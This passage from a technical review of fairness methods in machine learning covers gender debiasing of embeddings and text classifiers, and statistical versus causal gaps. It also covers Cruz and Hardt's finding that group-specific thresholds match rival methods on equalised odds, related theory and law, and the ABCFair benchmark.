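One response is to subtract more directions. *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?* (Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi, 2026) did this step by step in three embeddings. Removing the first direction brought direct bias close to zero in all three. WEAT scores fell more slowly than direct bias and sometimes rose again as more directions were removed, while the words' neighbourhoods became increasingly distorted.

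Newer methods target what Gonen and Goldberg's classifier detected. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) look for a projection that makes the distributions of vectors for different genders indistinguishable. On a set of GloVe vectors, the method reduced a classifier's accuracy at guessing a word's gender from 100% to 51.8%, where chance is 50%. The embedding lost some quality, as its correlation with human ratings of word similarity dropped from 0.70 to 0.64.

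They also tried the method on BiasBios, a collection of nearly 400,000 online biographies of people in 28 occupations. The task is to predict a person's occupation from a biography that doesn't name it. After strong erasure, a classifier could guess a person's gender only 54.1% of the time, barely better than always guessing the more common one (53.5%). But occupation accuracy fell from 80% to 54%, and the gap in true positive rates between men and women only halved, from 0.156 to 0.082. A weaker setting kept accuracy at 73% and left a gap of 0.104. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) achieved similar erasure with a smaller loss of occupation accuracy. Three kinds of classifier guessed gender only 0.6 to 3.1 points better than the majority guess, and occupation accuracy stayed between 73% and 75%.

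Even a method that erases gender perfectly can leave a gap between men's and women's true positive rates, the metric that matters to a qualified applicant. A classifier whose inputs contain no information about gender selects men and women for each occupation at the same rate, which is demographic parity. Demographic parity usually conflicts with equal true positive rates when base rates differ, and the occupations in BiasBios have very different shares of women.

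### Statistical and causal gaps

In *Addressing Both Statistical and Causal Gender Fairness in NLP Models*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2024) found the same kind of mismatch in finished classifiers. They distinguish two ways of measuring a gender gap.

A statistical gap, the ordinary kind, compares real women with real men. If the classifier recognises 60% of female surgeons and 80% of male surgeons, the statistical gap in true positive rates is −20 percentage points.

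A causal gap compares each biography with an edited copy of itself. The researcher changes "she" to "he", "her" to "his" and so on, and checks whether the prediction changes. For an occupation y, the causal gap in true positive rates is

P(Ŷ=y | do(woman), Y=y) − P(Ŷ=y | do(man), Y=y),

where "do" means that the researcher has set the gender words in every biography of that occupation to female or male. This resembles the individual-discrimination metric that Islam and colleagues used on tables of data, except that it keeps the direction of the change.

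Suppose a classifier ignores gender words and recognises surgeons only by the word "trauma", which appears in 80 of 100 male surgeons' biographies and 60 of 100 female surgeons'. Replacing "she" with "he" changes no predictions, so the causal gap is zero, but the statistical gap is still −20 points. If the classifier also raised the scores of biographies containing "she" just enough to recognise another 20 of the women, this would close the statistical gap but create a causal one.

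Chen, Ji and Evans confirmed the first half of this on BiasBios with a simple model that gives each word a weight for each occupation and ignores word order. Setting the weights of all gender words to zero eliminated every occupation's causal gap but left most statistical gaps. In the unaltered model, the two gaps sometimes favoured different genders. The model's recognition rate was 10.5 points higher for female physicians than for male ones, but changing the gender words to female slightly lowered the rate for physicians. For pastors, the statistical gap favoured women by 1.3 points and the causal gap favoured men by 8.8.

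Supporters of causal metrics argue that a statistical gap cannot show that gender caused the difference, because men's and women's biographies differ in many ways. A statistical gap is easier to measure, because it requires no edited texts, which can be nonsensical. The edits are also incomplete. On BiasBios, Chen, Ji and Evans swapped only pronouns and titles such as "Mr" and "Ms", which leaves first names such as Alice in place. A causal gap of zero therefore means that swapping the listed words does not change the classifier's predictions, but first names may still affect them. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (Jung, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with images and traces remaining group gaps to traits such as hair length that correlate with sex.

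### Gender-swapped biographies

Counterfactual data augmentation is a debiasing method that closely matches the causal gap. The developer copies each training text, swaps the gender words and gives the copy the same label. *FairLangProc* (2025) describes a one-sided version, which discards the original text, and a two-sided version, which keeps both. Chen, Ji and Evans used the two-sided version. For every nurse described as "she", the training data then contains an identical nurse described as "he", so the pronoun doesn't help predict the occupation. On BiasBios, the training copies and the causal test use the same word list. Most earlier studies of this method used only causal metrics, and Chen, Ji and Evans found one exception.

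They compared it with three methods aimed at statistical gaps: reweighing; oversampling, which repeats examples from under-represented groups; and undersampling, which removes examples from over-represented ones. All four are pre-processing methods, so the stage at which they act cannot explain differences in their results.

The classifiers were BERT and ALBERT, language models that the researchers trained further on the biographies. The table gives BERT's results, averaged over three runs, with gaps in percentage points. To get one figure for 28 occupations, the researchers squared each occupation's gap, averaged the squares and took the square root.

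| Method | Accuracy | Statistical TPR gap | Causal TPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 95.64% | 7.47 | 1.46 |
| Gender-swapped copies | 95.65% | 6.49 | 0.14 |
| Oversampling | 95.69% | 6.16 | 0.81 |
| Undersampling | 94.95% | 5.26 | 0.60 |
| Reweighing | 95.51% | 4.63 | 0.38 |

Training on gender-swapped copies cut the causal gap by about 90%, but the statistical gap fell by only one point, roughly the variation between runs. This method ranks first of the four on the causal metric and last on the statistical metric. Similarly, for ALBERT, the causal gap fell from 2.57 to 0.21, while the statistical gap fell only from 7.85 to 7.27.

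The mismatch mostly affects pronoun swapping, which does nothing about other differences between women's and men's biographies. Reweighing targets the statistical gap and reduced it by 38%, but it also cut the causal gap by 74%. This is probably because reweighing makes gender and occupation independent in the training data, so "she" alone no longer predicts "nurse".

The timing of the swaps also matters. Chen, Ji and Evans tested Zari, a version of ALBERT whose original training included gender-swapped text. After ordinary further training on the biographies, Zari had a causal gap of 2.85 and a statistical gap of 8.35. Neither was better than plain ALBERT's. Adding swapped copies during the later training reduced the causal gap to 0.22.

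### Toxic comments

The second test used Jigsaw, a collection of about 1.8 million online comments that people had rated for toxicity. Chen, Ji and Evans kept only comments that clearly mention either women or men, which left about 42,500 for training and 5,400 for testing. Gender here refers to the people mentioned in a comment, not its writer.

The next table shows gaps for BERT in percentage points, averaged over five runs. A positive gap means a higher rate for comments about women. The first pair of columns compares how often the classifier labels comments as toxic. The other two pairs compare how often it correctly labels toxic comments and non-toxic comments.

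| Method | Labelled toxic: statistical | Causal | Toxic, correct: statistical | Causal | Non-toxic, correct: statistical | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | −2.79 | 0.89 | −2.77 | 2.33 | 1.28 | −0.73 |
| Gender-swapped copies | −3.02 | 0.25 | −2.62 | 0.36 | 1.52 | −0.24 |
| Oversampling | −1.21 | 1.33 | 2.21 | 5.24 | 0.20 | −0.88 |
| Undersampling | −1.54 | 1.67 | 1.61 | 4.56 | 0.37 | −1.34 |
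| Reweighing | −1.44 | 1.44 | 2.09 | 4.92 | 0.39 | −1.05 |
| Oversampling + copies | −2.09 | 0.18 | −1.11 | 0.39 | 0.79 | −0.15 |
| Undersampling + copies | −1.90 | 0.11 | −1.66 | 0.14 | 0.57 | −0.11 |
| Reweighing + copies | −1.76 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 1.08 | 0.62 | −0.24 |

Without debiasing, the two kinds of metric show bias in opposite directions. The classifier labels comments about men as toxic more often than comments about women, but changing a comment's gender words to female makes the classifier more likely to label it toxic.

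Chen, Ji and Evans conclude that each family of methods improves its own kind of metric and worsens the other. The evidence that it worsens the other is strong for the statistical methods. Each of the three widened all three causal gaps, and the gap for toxic comments roughly doubled. The evidence is weaker for gender-swapped copies, which widened two statistical gaps and narrowed the third, all by amounts close to or below the variation between runs.

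The signs of the gaps may explain why reweighing reduced the causal gap on BiasBios but increased it on Jigsaw. In the Jigsaw training data, 12.1% of comments about men and 10.0% of comments about women are toxic. Balancing the data removes this association between men and toxicity, which makes the classifier more likely to label comments about women as toxic. This shift moved the negative statistical gap closer to zero (−2.79 to −1.44) but increased the causal gap, which was already positive (0.89 to 1.44). The other two pairs of columns show the same pattern. On BiasBios the two gaps mostly have the same sign, so one shift can reduce both.

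The base rates also give reason to doubt reweighing's apparent improvement. If the test data resemble the training data, a perfect classifier would have a gap of about −2.1 in how often it labels comments as toxic. The ordinary classifier's gap is −2.79, about 0.7 points below that value, and reweighing's is −1.44, about 0.6 points above it. Reweighing clearly improves demographic parity, but it hardly brings the labelling rates closer to the true ones.

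### Combining both kinds of method

Since the two families correct different things, Chen, Ji and Evans combined them. On Jigsaw, all three combinations reduced all six gaps compared with no debiasing, but lost some of the statistical methods' gains. Oversampling alone brought the statistical gap in toxic labels to −1.21, while oversampling with gender-swapped copies brought it only to −2.09.

The combinations worked better on BiasBios. Reweighing with swapped copies gave BERT a statistical gap of 4.60 and a causal gap of 0.15, at an accuracy of 95.78%. That matches reweighing alone on the statistical metric and nearly matches swapped copies alone on the causal one. Undersampling with swapped copies had similar gaps, 4.67 and 0.13, but lost about half a point of accuracy.

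The same way of combining the methods did not work well on both data sets. On BiasBios, the researchers balanced the data first and then added gender-swapped copies, each with the same weight as its original. This worked poorly on Jigsaw, perhaps because many comments mention both men and women, and a swap can reverse which gender predominates. For Jigsaw, they instead balanced originals and copies separately, and for reweighing they gave every copy a weight of 1. With oversampling, this change reduced the statistical gap in toxic labels from 2.73 to 2.09 points but raised the causal gap from 0.01 to 0.18. A developer who combines the methods still has to decide how much each metric matters.

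In a later study, *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection*, Bauer, Kaushal and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on posts in which they had replaced terms for social groups, such as nationalities and religions, with others. All four of their ways of generating the replacements improved the group metrics, which seems at first to contradict the results above. The demographic-parity gap fell from 0.38 to between 0.06 and 0.18, and the equalised-odds gap from 0.53 to between 0.11 and 0.36. The causal results were mixed. The effect of changing the group term fell from 0.36 to about 0.01 or less in short non-toxic phrases, but rose from 0.11 to between 0.20 and 0.32 in toxic phrases.

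The design of the test may explain the group results. Bauer and colleagues inserted 85 group terms into the same 34 phrases, and they appear to have calculated the group metrics on these sentences too. If so, the texts for each group differed only in the group term, whereas men's and women's biographies in BiasBios also differ in other ways that can create a statistical gap. The group metrics also compare broad categories, such as nationality with religion. A classifier that treats "Moroccan" more harshly than "Dutch" can still have a small gap between categories, because both terms count as nationalities.

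## Post-processing against its rivals: 11,000 models scored on equalised odds

Many researchers took post-processing for the weakest of the three kinds of intervention, and the 2–5% deficit in accuracy that Islam and colleagues reported in 2022 seemed to confirm it. Cruz and Hardt (2024), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, tested this belief by training 11,000 models and scoring them all on equalised odds. They found that setting a separate threshold for each group, on top of the most accurate model available, did at least as well as every rival at every level of fairness. (Moritz Hardt also co-invented the method that came out ahead.)

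### Unequal slack and unequal base models

Cruz and Hardt trace post-processing's poor reputation to two errors in earlier comparisons.

One error is to compare methods at different levels of equalised-odds violation. Pre- and in-processing methods rarely equalise error rates exactly. Developers usually use post-processing to make the rates exactly equal, because the original algorithm does this and popular software had no efficient way to allow a small violation. Exact equality can reduce accuracy considerably. In an example from Cruz and Hardt's conference slides, an unconstrained model is 80.1% accurate and has a violation of 0.44. Thresholds that allow a violation of 0.05 reduce accuracy to 79.9%, while thresholds that allow none reduce it to 77.6%.

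The lending example contains a milder case. In-processing for equal opportunity was 81.2% accurate and left an equalised-odds violation of 0.05, while post-processing for equalised odds was 80.5% accurate and left none. If the bank decided a random 28% of applications with its original model and the rest with the post-processed one, the violation would also be 0.05 and accuracy would be 81.1%, so almost all of the in-processing method's lead came from the violation it left.

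The other error is comparing fairness methods that use unequal base models. Gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones, usually beats logistic regression on tabular data. A fairness method built on gradient boosting will therefore tend to beat one built on logistic regression, regardless of how either method handles fairness.

### Unprocessing

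Some in-processing methods train their own models, so a researcher can't always solve the second problem by giving every method the same base model. Cruz and Hardt instead recover an unconstrained model from each fair one. They take the fair model's scores and choose the group thresholds that give the highest accuracy, with no limit on the fairness violation. They call this unprocessing because it is roughly the inverse of post-processing.

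They explain the idea with two models, A and B. The figures here are invented.

1. Model A is an ordinary model with 82% accuracy and a violation of 0.30. Post-processing it to exact equality gives a model Ã with 78% accuracy and no violation.
2. Model B comes from a rival fairness method. It has 80% accuracy and a violation of 0.10, so it is more accurate than Ã but less fair, and neither beats the other.
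3. Unprocessing B gives B*, with 81% accuracy and a violation of 0.28.
4. A and B* are both unconstrained, so the researcher can compare their accuracy directly. A is ahead by one point.
5. The researcher post-processes both to the same violation, such as B's original 0.10, and compares them again.

If A stays ahead in the last step, B's apparent advantage over Ã came from B's slack. But A is not guaranteed to stay ahead. Its scores could be better on average but worse for one small group, and equalised odds would then limit the model's performance on every group to what it can achieve on that one. The 11,000 models were meant to show whether the order holds in practice.

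Unprocessing hardly changes an ordinary model. Suppose its scores are calibrated within each group, so that 70% of the applicants with a score of 0.7 repay. Accepting someone with score t costs the bank (1 − t) × c_FP on average, where c_FP is the cost of a default, and rejecting them costs t × c_FN, where c_FN is the cost of losing a good customer. The two are equal at

t = c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN),

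which does not depend on the group. If both mistakes cost the same, the best threshold is 0.5 for everybody, and that is where an ordinary model already has it. Ordinary training tends to produce scores that are calibrated in this way.

Fairness training shifts the groups' scores relative to each other, and unprocessing undoes the shift. On an income prediction task, Cruz and Hardt found that unprocessing models trained with exponentiated gradient moved them to the high accuracy and high violation of equalised odds seen in ordinary models. Post-processing moved the ordinary models towards lower accuracy and lower violation. The two kinds of models had apparently learned much the same thing about people and differed mainly in their decision thresholds.

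### Choosing thresholds with slack

The original algorithm for equalised odds searches for a single point (a false positive rate and a true positive rate) that every group can reach. With slack, each group may have its own point as long as the points are close together. Cruz and Hardt find the best set of points with a linear program, which minimises a weighted sum under linear constraints. Standard software usually solves it in a few seconds.

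1. For each group s, plot the ROC curve.
2. Take the convex hull of the curve, the smallest region without dents that contains it. A bank that picks at random between two thresholds can reach any point on the straight line between them, so it can reach every point in the hull.
3. Consider every way of choosing one point (FPRₛ, TPRₛ) from each group's hull such that, for any two groups a and b, |FPR_a − FPR_b| ≤ r and |TPR_a − TPR_b| ≤ r. Here r is the slack.
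4. Among these, take the choice that minimises

c_FP × P(Y=0) × FPR + c_FN × P(Y=1) × (1 − TPR).

FPR and TPR without a subscript are the rates for the whole population. FPR is the average of the groups' false positive rates, weighted by each group's share of the truly negative people. TPR is the average of their true positive rates, weighted by each group's share of the truly positive people. If both costs are 1, the sum is the error rate. Setting r to 0 gives the original method, and removing the limit on r gives unprocessing. With four groups, the program has only eight variables.

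Accuracy under such a program rises with slack, but each equal increase in slack adds no more accuracy than the one before. This is why so much of the accuracy loss in the slide example came from removing the last 0.05 of slack. In one of the paper's examples, a slack of 0.05 lets every group stay on the edge of its own hull, so the original method's random decisions are unnecessary.

### Twenty pairings, fifty settings each

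Cruz and Hardt combined five fairness methods with four kinds of base model wherever the software allowed, and also included the base models on their own.

| Method | Stage | Base models | Pairings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | Gradient boosting, random forest, neural network, logistic regression | 4 |
| Learning fair representations | Pre | All four | 4 |
| Correlation remover | Pre | All four | 4 |
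| Exponentiated gradient | In | All four | 4 |
| Grid search | In | All except neural network | 3 |
| FairGBM | In | Gradient boosting | 1 |

Learning Fair Representations rewrites each person's record to keep useful information while hiding group membership. The correlation remover removes the linear correlation between group membership and the other features. Grid search is the single-model variant of exponentiated gradient. FairGBM is gradient boosting under a fairness constraint.

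They trained each of the 20 pairings with 50 randomly chosen settings, such as different numbers of trees, giving 1,000 models per data set. This gave the rivals a generous chance, since the settings alone can change a model's fairness a good deal.

Five prediction tasks came from the American Community Survey, a large US census survey, each with 0.6 to 2.3 million records. The sensitive attribute was race, in four groups (White, Black, Asian and other). The researchers repeated all five tasks with only the White and Black groups. The eleventh scenario used a medical survey of 49,075 people in three groups to predict heavy use of health services. The study compared 11,000 models across the 11 scenarios.

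They deliberately left out COMPAS and German Credit, two data sets that Islam and colleagues had used. Earlier work had found measurement biases in COMPAS, along with features that reveal the outcome. German Credit has only 1,000 records from 1973–1975, and its coding makes it impossible to determine a person's sex accurately.

For each census task, they used 60% of the records for training, 20% for validation and 20% for the final test. On the validation data, they unprocessed all 1,000 models and picked the most accurate, ignoring fairness. They then calculated thresholds for that model at every slack from zero to its own violation, in steps of 0.01. Finally, they scored these versions and all 1,000 original models on the test data.

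### One model beats or matches the rest

In all 11 scenarios, setting thresholds on the most accurate model beat or matched every other model at every level of equalised odds violation. "Matched" means within a 95% confidence interval, so some other models may be better by margins too small to detect. The medical survey is the weakest evidence because its intervals were the widest.

Unequal base models do not explain the result. It held when Cruz and Hardt repeated the analysis using only models based on gradient boosting. They also compared pairs of models on the income task, for example a gradient-boosting model with a random forest trained by exponentiated gradient. In each pair, the model that was more accurate after unprocessing was also at least as accurate at every level of equalised-odds violation.

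Exponentiated gradient and FairGBM had the best trade-offs between accuracy and fairness among the rivals to post-processing, while the pre-processing methods had poor ones. One of the pre-processing methods, learning fair representations, could reach a low violation of equalised odds, but only with a large loss of accuracy. FairGBM took little longer than ordinary gradient boosting, whereas exponentiated gradient took at least ten times as long.

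Cruz and Hardt repeated the experiment with two groups to make it easier for the rival methods, which then had only two constraints to satisfy, but this made the task easier for every method. On the income task, the best unconstrained model had a violation of 0.16 instead of 0.38. On the mobility and employment tasks, the violation was below 0.01 before any intervention. These two tasks therefore barely test fairness interventions, and Cruz and Hardt advise against using them as fairness benchmarks.

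### When a fairness method supplies the best scores

These models were the most accurate on the five census tasks with four groups:

| Task | Most accurate model after unprocessing | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Income | Gradient boosting | 82.1% |
| Public health coverage | Gradient boosting | 80.8% |
| Travel time to work | Gradient boosting with correlation remover | 71.3% |
| Employment | Gradient boosting with correlation remover | 83.1% |
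| Mobility (change of address) | Gradient boosting with grid search | 77.0% |

On three of the five tasks, the winning thresholds were applied to a model trained with a fairness method. Unprocessing had removed whatever the method did to equalise error rates and left a more accurate set of scores, so these results do not support using such methods to make a model fairer. Cruz and Hardt suggest that some fairness methods benefit from using far more computing power, and they cite work in which fairness constraints help a model to generalise.

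The margins may also be tiny. For employment, the best model is paired with the correlation remover in the main analysis but with grid search in the chart limited to gradient boosting. Both analyses cover both methods, so the leaders were probably almost tied.

Cruz and Hardt's recipe is to take the best unconstrained model and optimise the group thresholds. A developer who follows it should also include fairness methods among the candidates for that model and compare the candidates after unprocessing.

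### The earlier deficit in accuracy

Islam and colleagues used logistic regression under all their pre- and post-processing methods, so one of the two errors, unequal base models, can't explain the 2–5% deficit when post-processing is compared with pre-processing. It could explain some of the deficit against in-processing, whose methods trained their own models.

Unequal slack could affect both comparisons. The original threshold method aims for exact equality, and in the slide example the last step to exact equality lowered accuracy by 2.3 points, about the size of the deficit. But on Adult, the method hardly narrowed the gap in error rates, so its lower accuracy did not come with the expected equality. The three in-processing methods with the same target came closer to it and were also one to four points more accurate.

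Something else probably went wrong there. Thresholds that equalise the rates on the training data can fail to equalise them for new people. The software may matter too, since some versions of the method, including the one Agrawal and colleagues tested, adjust finished decisions rather than scores. Hardt and colleagues expect better results from scores, because a score carries more information than a yes or no.

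The other two post-processing methods in that comparison have other targets, so an experiment on equalised odds does not affect their results. But it gives a strong reason to doubt Islam and colleagues' explanation that intervening after training in itself reduces accuracy.

### Is equalised odds a neutral metric?

Cruz and Hardt's charts plot accuracy against equalised-odds violation. The linear program maximises accuracy while limiting that violation, so it fits this test as closely as any method could. A rival with another target can do well on the test only indirectly.

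Learning fair representations is one such rival. *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (Oldfield, Xu and Kandanaarachchi, 2025) describes its aim as statistical parity, another name for demographic parity. The correlation remover doesn't use true outcomes, which equalised odds depends on. In the lending example, pre-processing for demographic parity left a larger equalised-odds violation than no intervention. Learning fair representations and the correlation remover make up 8 of the 16 pairings that involve a fairness method, and their poor results on equalised odds are weak evidence about how well they achieve their own aims.

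The in-processing methods, unlike the other rivals, can aim at equalised odds. Fairlearn's *Mitigation*, the guide to the software behind exponentiated gradient and grid search, lists it among the constraints that developers can choose. In an appendix on the two-group experiments, Cruz and Hardt give the constrained methods one limit on the gap in false positive rates and one on the gap in true positive rates, which together make up equalised odds. The appendix does not state each method's target separately; the detailed settings are in the code that accompanies the paper. The comparison is therefore fair only between thresholds and the eight in-processing pairings, and thresholds won or drew there too.

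Defrance and colleagues, by contrast, argue that no general leaderboard for fairness methods can exist, because what counts as bias depends so much on the social and technical setting. On this view, a researcher should judge the learning fair representations method by demographic parity, or by how well its rewritten records serve tasks that nobody has planned yet, rather than rank it on equalised odds.

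Both sides have a point because they are answering different questions. A designer wants to know whether a method achieves what it was built for, while a hospital that must equalise its error rates wants to know which method does that best, whatever each was designed for. When base rates differ, the methods' targets conflict, so no single metric can be neutral between methods with different targets, but it can still fairly compare methods that share one. Cruz and Hardt's advice applies "if your goal is to equalize error rates", and they take no position on whether that should be the goal.

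Theory suggests that post-processing would also do well on other metrics if the developer refitted it to each. Hardt and colleagues prove this for every metric that depends only on decisions, groups and true outcomes, including demographic parity and predictive parity. They start from the best possible score, which is the true probability of a positive outcome given everything known about a person. For any fair classifier, each person's features can be replaced with those of another random person from the same group with the same score. This leaves the accuracy and all the group rates unchanged, because the true outcome depends on the features only through the score. The new decisions use only score and group, so a rule based on those two things can match any fair classifier.

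*Meta Optimality for Demographic Parity Constrained Regression via Post-Processing* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for models that predict a number, such as a salary, under demographic parity. It advises practitioners to improve the ordinary model and then adapt it. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (2024) derives methods for all three stages that aim at the same optimal fair classifier, so in principle the choice of stage need not affect the result.

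The refitting is essential because thresholds fitted to equalised odds left a large selection gap in the lending example. Cruz and Hardt's software can equalise true positive rates, false positive rates, or both, but its PyPI download page, *Achieve error-rate parity between protected groups for any predictor*, lists demographic parity only as a planned feature.

### A threshold inside a pre-processing benchmark

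Keeping the stages apart in a comparison is hard because every method needs a threshold. Oldfield and colleagues built FairPrep, a benchmark for pre-processing methods only. It trains one model on the original data and another on the altered data, then tries every threshold from 0.01 to 0.99 and identifies the one that best balances fairness and accuracy. The same threshold applies to every group, but choosing it still changes the outputs of a finished model. The benchmark therefore measures pre-processing plus a mild form of post-processing.

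Unlike a comparison at a single threshold, the sweep can show that a method that does badly at 0.5 does well at 0.4. For a logistic regression on Adult, Oldfield and colleagues found that reweighing kept most fairness metrics closer to their ideal across the range of thresholds, with balanced accuracy (the average of the true positive and true negative rates) about as high as without it. The ordinary model's fairness depended much more on the threshold.

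FairPrep also scores the altered data before any training by comparing the groups' recorded outcomes. In these scores, the match between method and metric determines the result in advance.

| Method | Ratio of positive outcomes between groups, Adult | Share of positive outcomes, Adult | Share of positive outcomes, COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 0.36 | 23.9% | 53.0% |
| Reweighing | 1.00 | 23.9% | 53.0% |
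| Disparate impact remover | 0.36 | 23.9% | 53.0% |
| Optimised pre-processing | 0.82 | 25.2% | 52.9% |
| Learning fair representations | 0.60 | 9.5% | 3.1% |

Reweighing gets a perfect ratio by construction. The disparate impact remover, Feldman's method, gets no improvement because it changes features but not outcomes. Oldfield and colleagues conclude that its changes are insufficient on their own, but the test could not have shown otherwise. In Islam and colleagues' comparison, a model trained on data altered by the remover had much more equal selection rates.

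The last row may help explain why learning fair representations did so badly in Cruz and Hardt's experiment. On COMPAS it turned almost all outcomes negative, and on German Credit it turned all of them positive. A model trained on such data would treat nearly everybody alike, so it would be fair on most metrics but wouldn't help a bank decide who should get a loan.

### A theorem and its counterexamples

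Cruz and Hardt say that their result should not surprise anyone, since theory had pointed to it in 2016. The near-optimality theorem mentioned earlier puts a number on what post-processing can lose. For equalised odds, Hardt and colleagues prove that

loss after post-processing ≤ lowest possible loss under equalised odds + 2√2 × d.

Here d measures how far the actual scores are from the best possible ones. It is the largest difference between the two sets of scores in the share of people above a threshold, across every combination of group, true outcome and threshold. If d is 0.01, the theorem allows post-processing to have an error rate up to 2.8 percentage points higher than the best fair classifier's. Many disputes between methods are about smaller differences, so the theorem makes the experimental result plausible but doesn't imply it.

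Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, show how badly post-processing can perform when the scores are poor. Their example has one feature and two groups, and half of all people repay. Group membership matches the outcome for 90% of people. The feature matches it for 80%, and is independent of the group once the outcome is known. A yes-or-no model trained only to minimise errors will use the group and ignore the feature. It is 90% accurate, and it accepts everybody in one group and nobody in the other.

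Post-processing can't repair this model. The model makes the same decision for everyone within a group, so the only way to equalise the error rates is to accept people from both groups at the same rate, regardless of whether they would repay, which lowers accuracy to 50%. A classifier that used only the feature would satisfy equalised odds and be right 80% of the time.

The failure disappears if the model returns probabilities. These are the true ones in the example:

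| | Feature positive | Feature negative |
|---|---|---|
| Group that mostly repays | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| Group that mostly defaults | 0.31 | 0.03 |

Thresholds of 0.8 for the upper row and 0.2 for the lower row accept exactly the people with a positive feature, so post-processing recovers the fair 80% classifier. The counterexample therefore does not contradict the theorem, which assumes scores close to the ones thresholded here.

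In another example, Woodworth and colleagues let the model return a number but restrict it to very simple formulas, and it again uses only the group. Post-processing then does no better than chance. They conclude that developers must consider fairness during training. They propose training a model under an approximate fairness constraint on half of the data, then post-processing it on the other half. Cruz and Hardt ended up with something similar on the mobility task, where they applied the thresholds to a model from grid search.

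None of the 11,000 models provided a real-life counterexample. Cruz and Hardt think this may be because gradient boosting comes close to the best possible scores on tables with hundreds of thousands of records. They think scores on smaller data sets may be further off, and they did not test images or text. *Bias Begins with Data* (2025), which presents a larger collection of data sets for such experiments, finds little clarity in the field about which data conditions make a fairness method succeed or fail.

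### Support and challenges since 2025

In *Where to Intervene?*, Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026) compared the three stages using models trained on synthetic records, which a program generates with added noise so that they reveal little about any real person. These conditions should be hard on all three stages. Across four data sets and three kinds of model, equalised-odds post-processing and reject option classification tended to offer the best trade-offs and were often on or near the Pareto frontier. Exponentiated gradient preserved accuracy well but reduced the gaps between groups less. Reweighing reduced the gaps reliably but often lowered accuracy noticeably. These results agree with Cruz and Hardt's on the strength of post-processing, although the size of the benefit depended on the metric and the amount of noise.

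Combining fairness-constrained training with post-processing has not produced a clear gain. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) reports an experiment that trained models under a fairness constraint until the fairness gap fell below a set level, then post-processed them. On two data sets, the combination's results generally fell between those of the two methods used separately.

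*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* reports less favourable results from applying Fairlearn's threshold method to eight tasks from seven data sources. The method improved 9 of the 14 combinations of model and task that started with a selection gap above 0.2, but worsened 3 of the 4 that started below 0.05. A model that is already nearly fair has little to gain, and errors in the thresholds can easily create a new gap.

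Each of the five failures among the large gaps reversed when the study either left out very small groups or fitted the thresholds on held-out data. The study originally fitted them on the training data, where a model's scores look better than they will on new people. Cruz and Hardt fitted theirs on separate validation data, with more than 100,000 people for each census task. A hospital with 2,000 patients can also set aside validation data, but far less of it. Identical runs of the study also gave different results until its author fixed the random numbers that the method uses for its random decisions.

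Optimising a method for one measure and scoring it on another can also distort a comparison. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) fitted post-processing thresholds to maximise balanced accuracy, while every rival kept its default threshold. Post-processing then lost 13.3 points of accuracy in the worst-off group but only 3.2 points of balanced accuracy. Much of the apparent damage came from this mismatch. Cruz and Hardt avoided it by both optimising and scoring on plain accuracy.

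### Knowing and using a person's group

The comparison was uneven in one respect, because the winning threshold method uses each applicant's group at decision time and exponentiated gradient does not. A bank that doesn't record race cannot use the threshold method, so exponentiated gradient may be its best option if it can get group labels for its training data.

The law can be an obstacle even when the information exists. In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act prohibits disparate treatment in employment, which means intentionally using race or another protected characteristic in a decision. *Are Two Heads the Same as One?* (2022) concludes that changing cutoff scores by race or sex explicitly violates Title VII.

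An employer that ignores group differences may also face a claim, this time of disparate impact, if a neutral-looking test puts one group at a disadvantage. *Don't let Ricci v. DeStefano Hold You Back* (2022) calls this a paradox. Its title refers to the case behind the firefighter data in Friedler and colleagues' benchmark, in which New Haven tried to account for the disparate impact of a promotion test and lost in court.

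In-processing may offer less legal protection than it seems to. *Are Two Heads the Same as One?* argues that other fair models behave like a model with explicit group cutoffs, and that disparate treatment can occur even when a system infers a person's race or sex instead of receiving it as an input. Since the relevant legal tests concern systematic behaviour, the paper concludes that these models also treat people differently by group. If courts accepted this argument, leaving the group out of a model's inputs would not be enough to make the model lawful, and post-processing would have less of a legal disadvantage against its rivals.

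## One metric, several readings: scores or decisions, which groups, whose labels

Cruz and Hardt scored every model on equalised odds, but naming a metric leaves other choices open. Even for demographic parity, a researcher must decide whether to compare the model's scores or its decisions, and between which groups. Accuracy and the error-rate metrics also depend on whose labels the researcher treats as the true outcomes. In 2024 Defrance and colleagues built ABCFair, a benchmark that varies these choices, and found that each can change which method looks best.

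ABCFair runs ten methods on the five census tasks that Cruz and Hardt used and on a small data set about school pupils. The base model is always a neural network. The benchmark covers seven fairness metrics, three ways of defining groups and two kinds of output. It compares each group's rate with the rate for the whole population:

violation = largest value, over all groups, of |group's rate / overall rate − 1|.

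If a model accepts 20% of everybody but only 15% of one group, the violation is at least 0.25. Cruz and Hardt subtracted one group's rate from another's, so a violation of 0.05 means something different in the two studies.

Defrance and colleagues assume that anyone who uses a fair model in practice has a largest tolerable violation, k, in mind. They train each method at several strengths, discard the models whose violation exceeds k, and report the best performance among the rest. This avoids comparing methods at unequal slack, which Cruz and Hardt criticised. If none of a method's models meets the limit, the table shows a dash, though the method might have met it at a strength nobody tried.

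### Scores or decisions

Defrance and colleagues report their main results on ACSPublicCoverage, where the task is to predict whether a person has public health insurance. They measure demographic parity in two ways. The "hard" version compares the share of each group predicted to have coverage, while the "soft" version compares the groups' average scores, which are the model's estimated probabilities of coverage.

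The performance measure also changes, from accuracy for decisions to AUROC, the area under the ROC curve, for scores. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive person has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. It is 50% for random scores and 100% for a perfect ranking.

The table shows each method's best result, in percent, for two groups. Without intervention, the model has an AUROC of 81.2% with a soft violation of 0.046, and an accuracy of 78.8% with a hard violation of 0.11.

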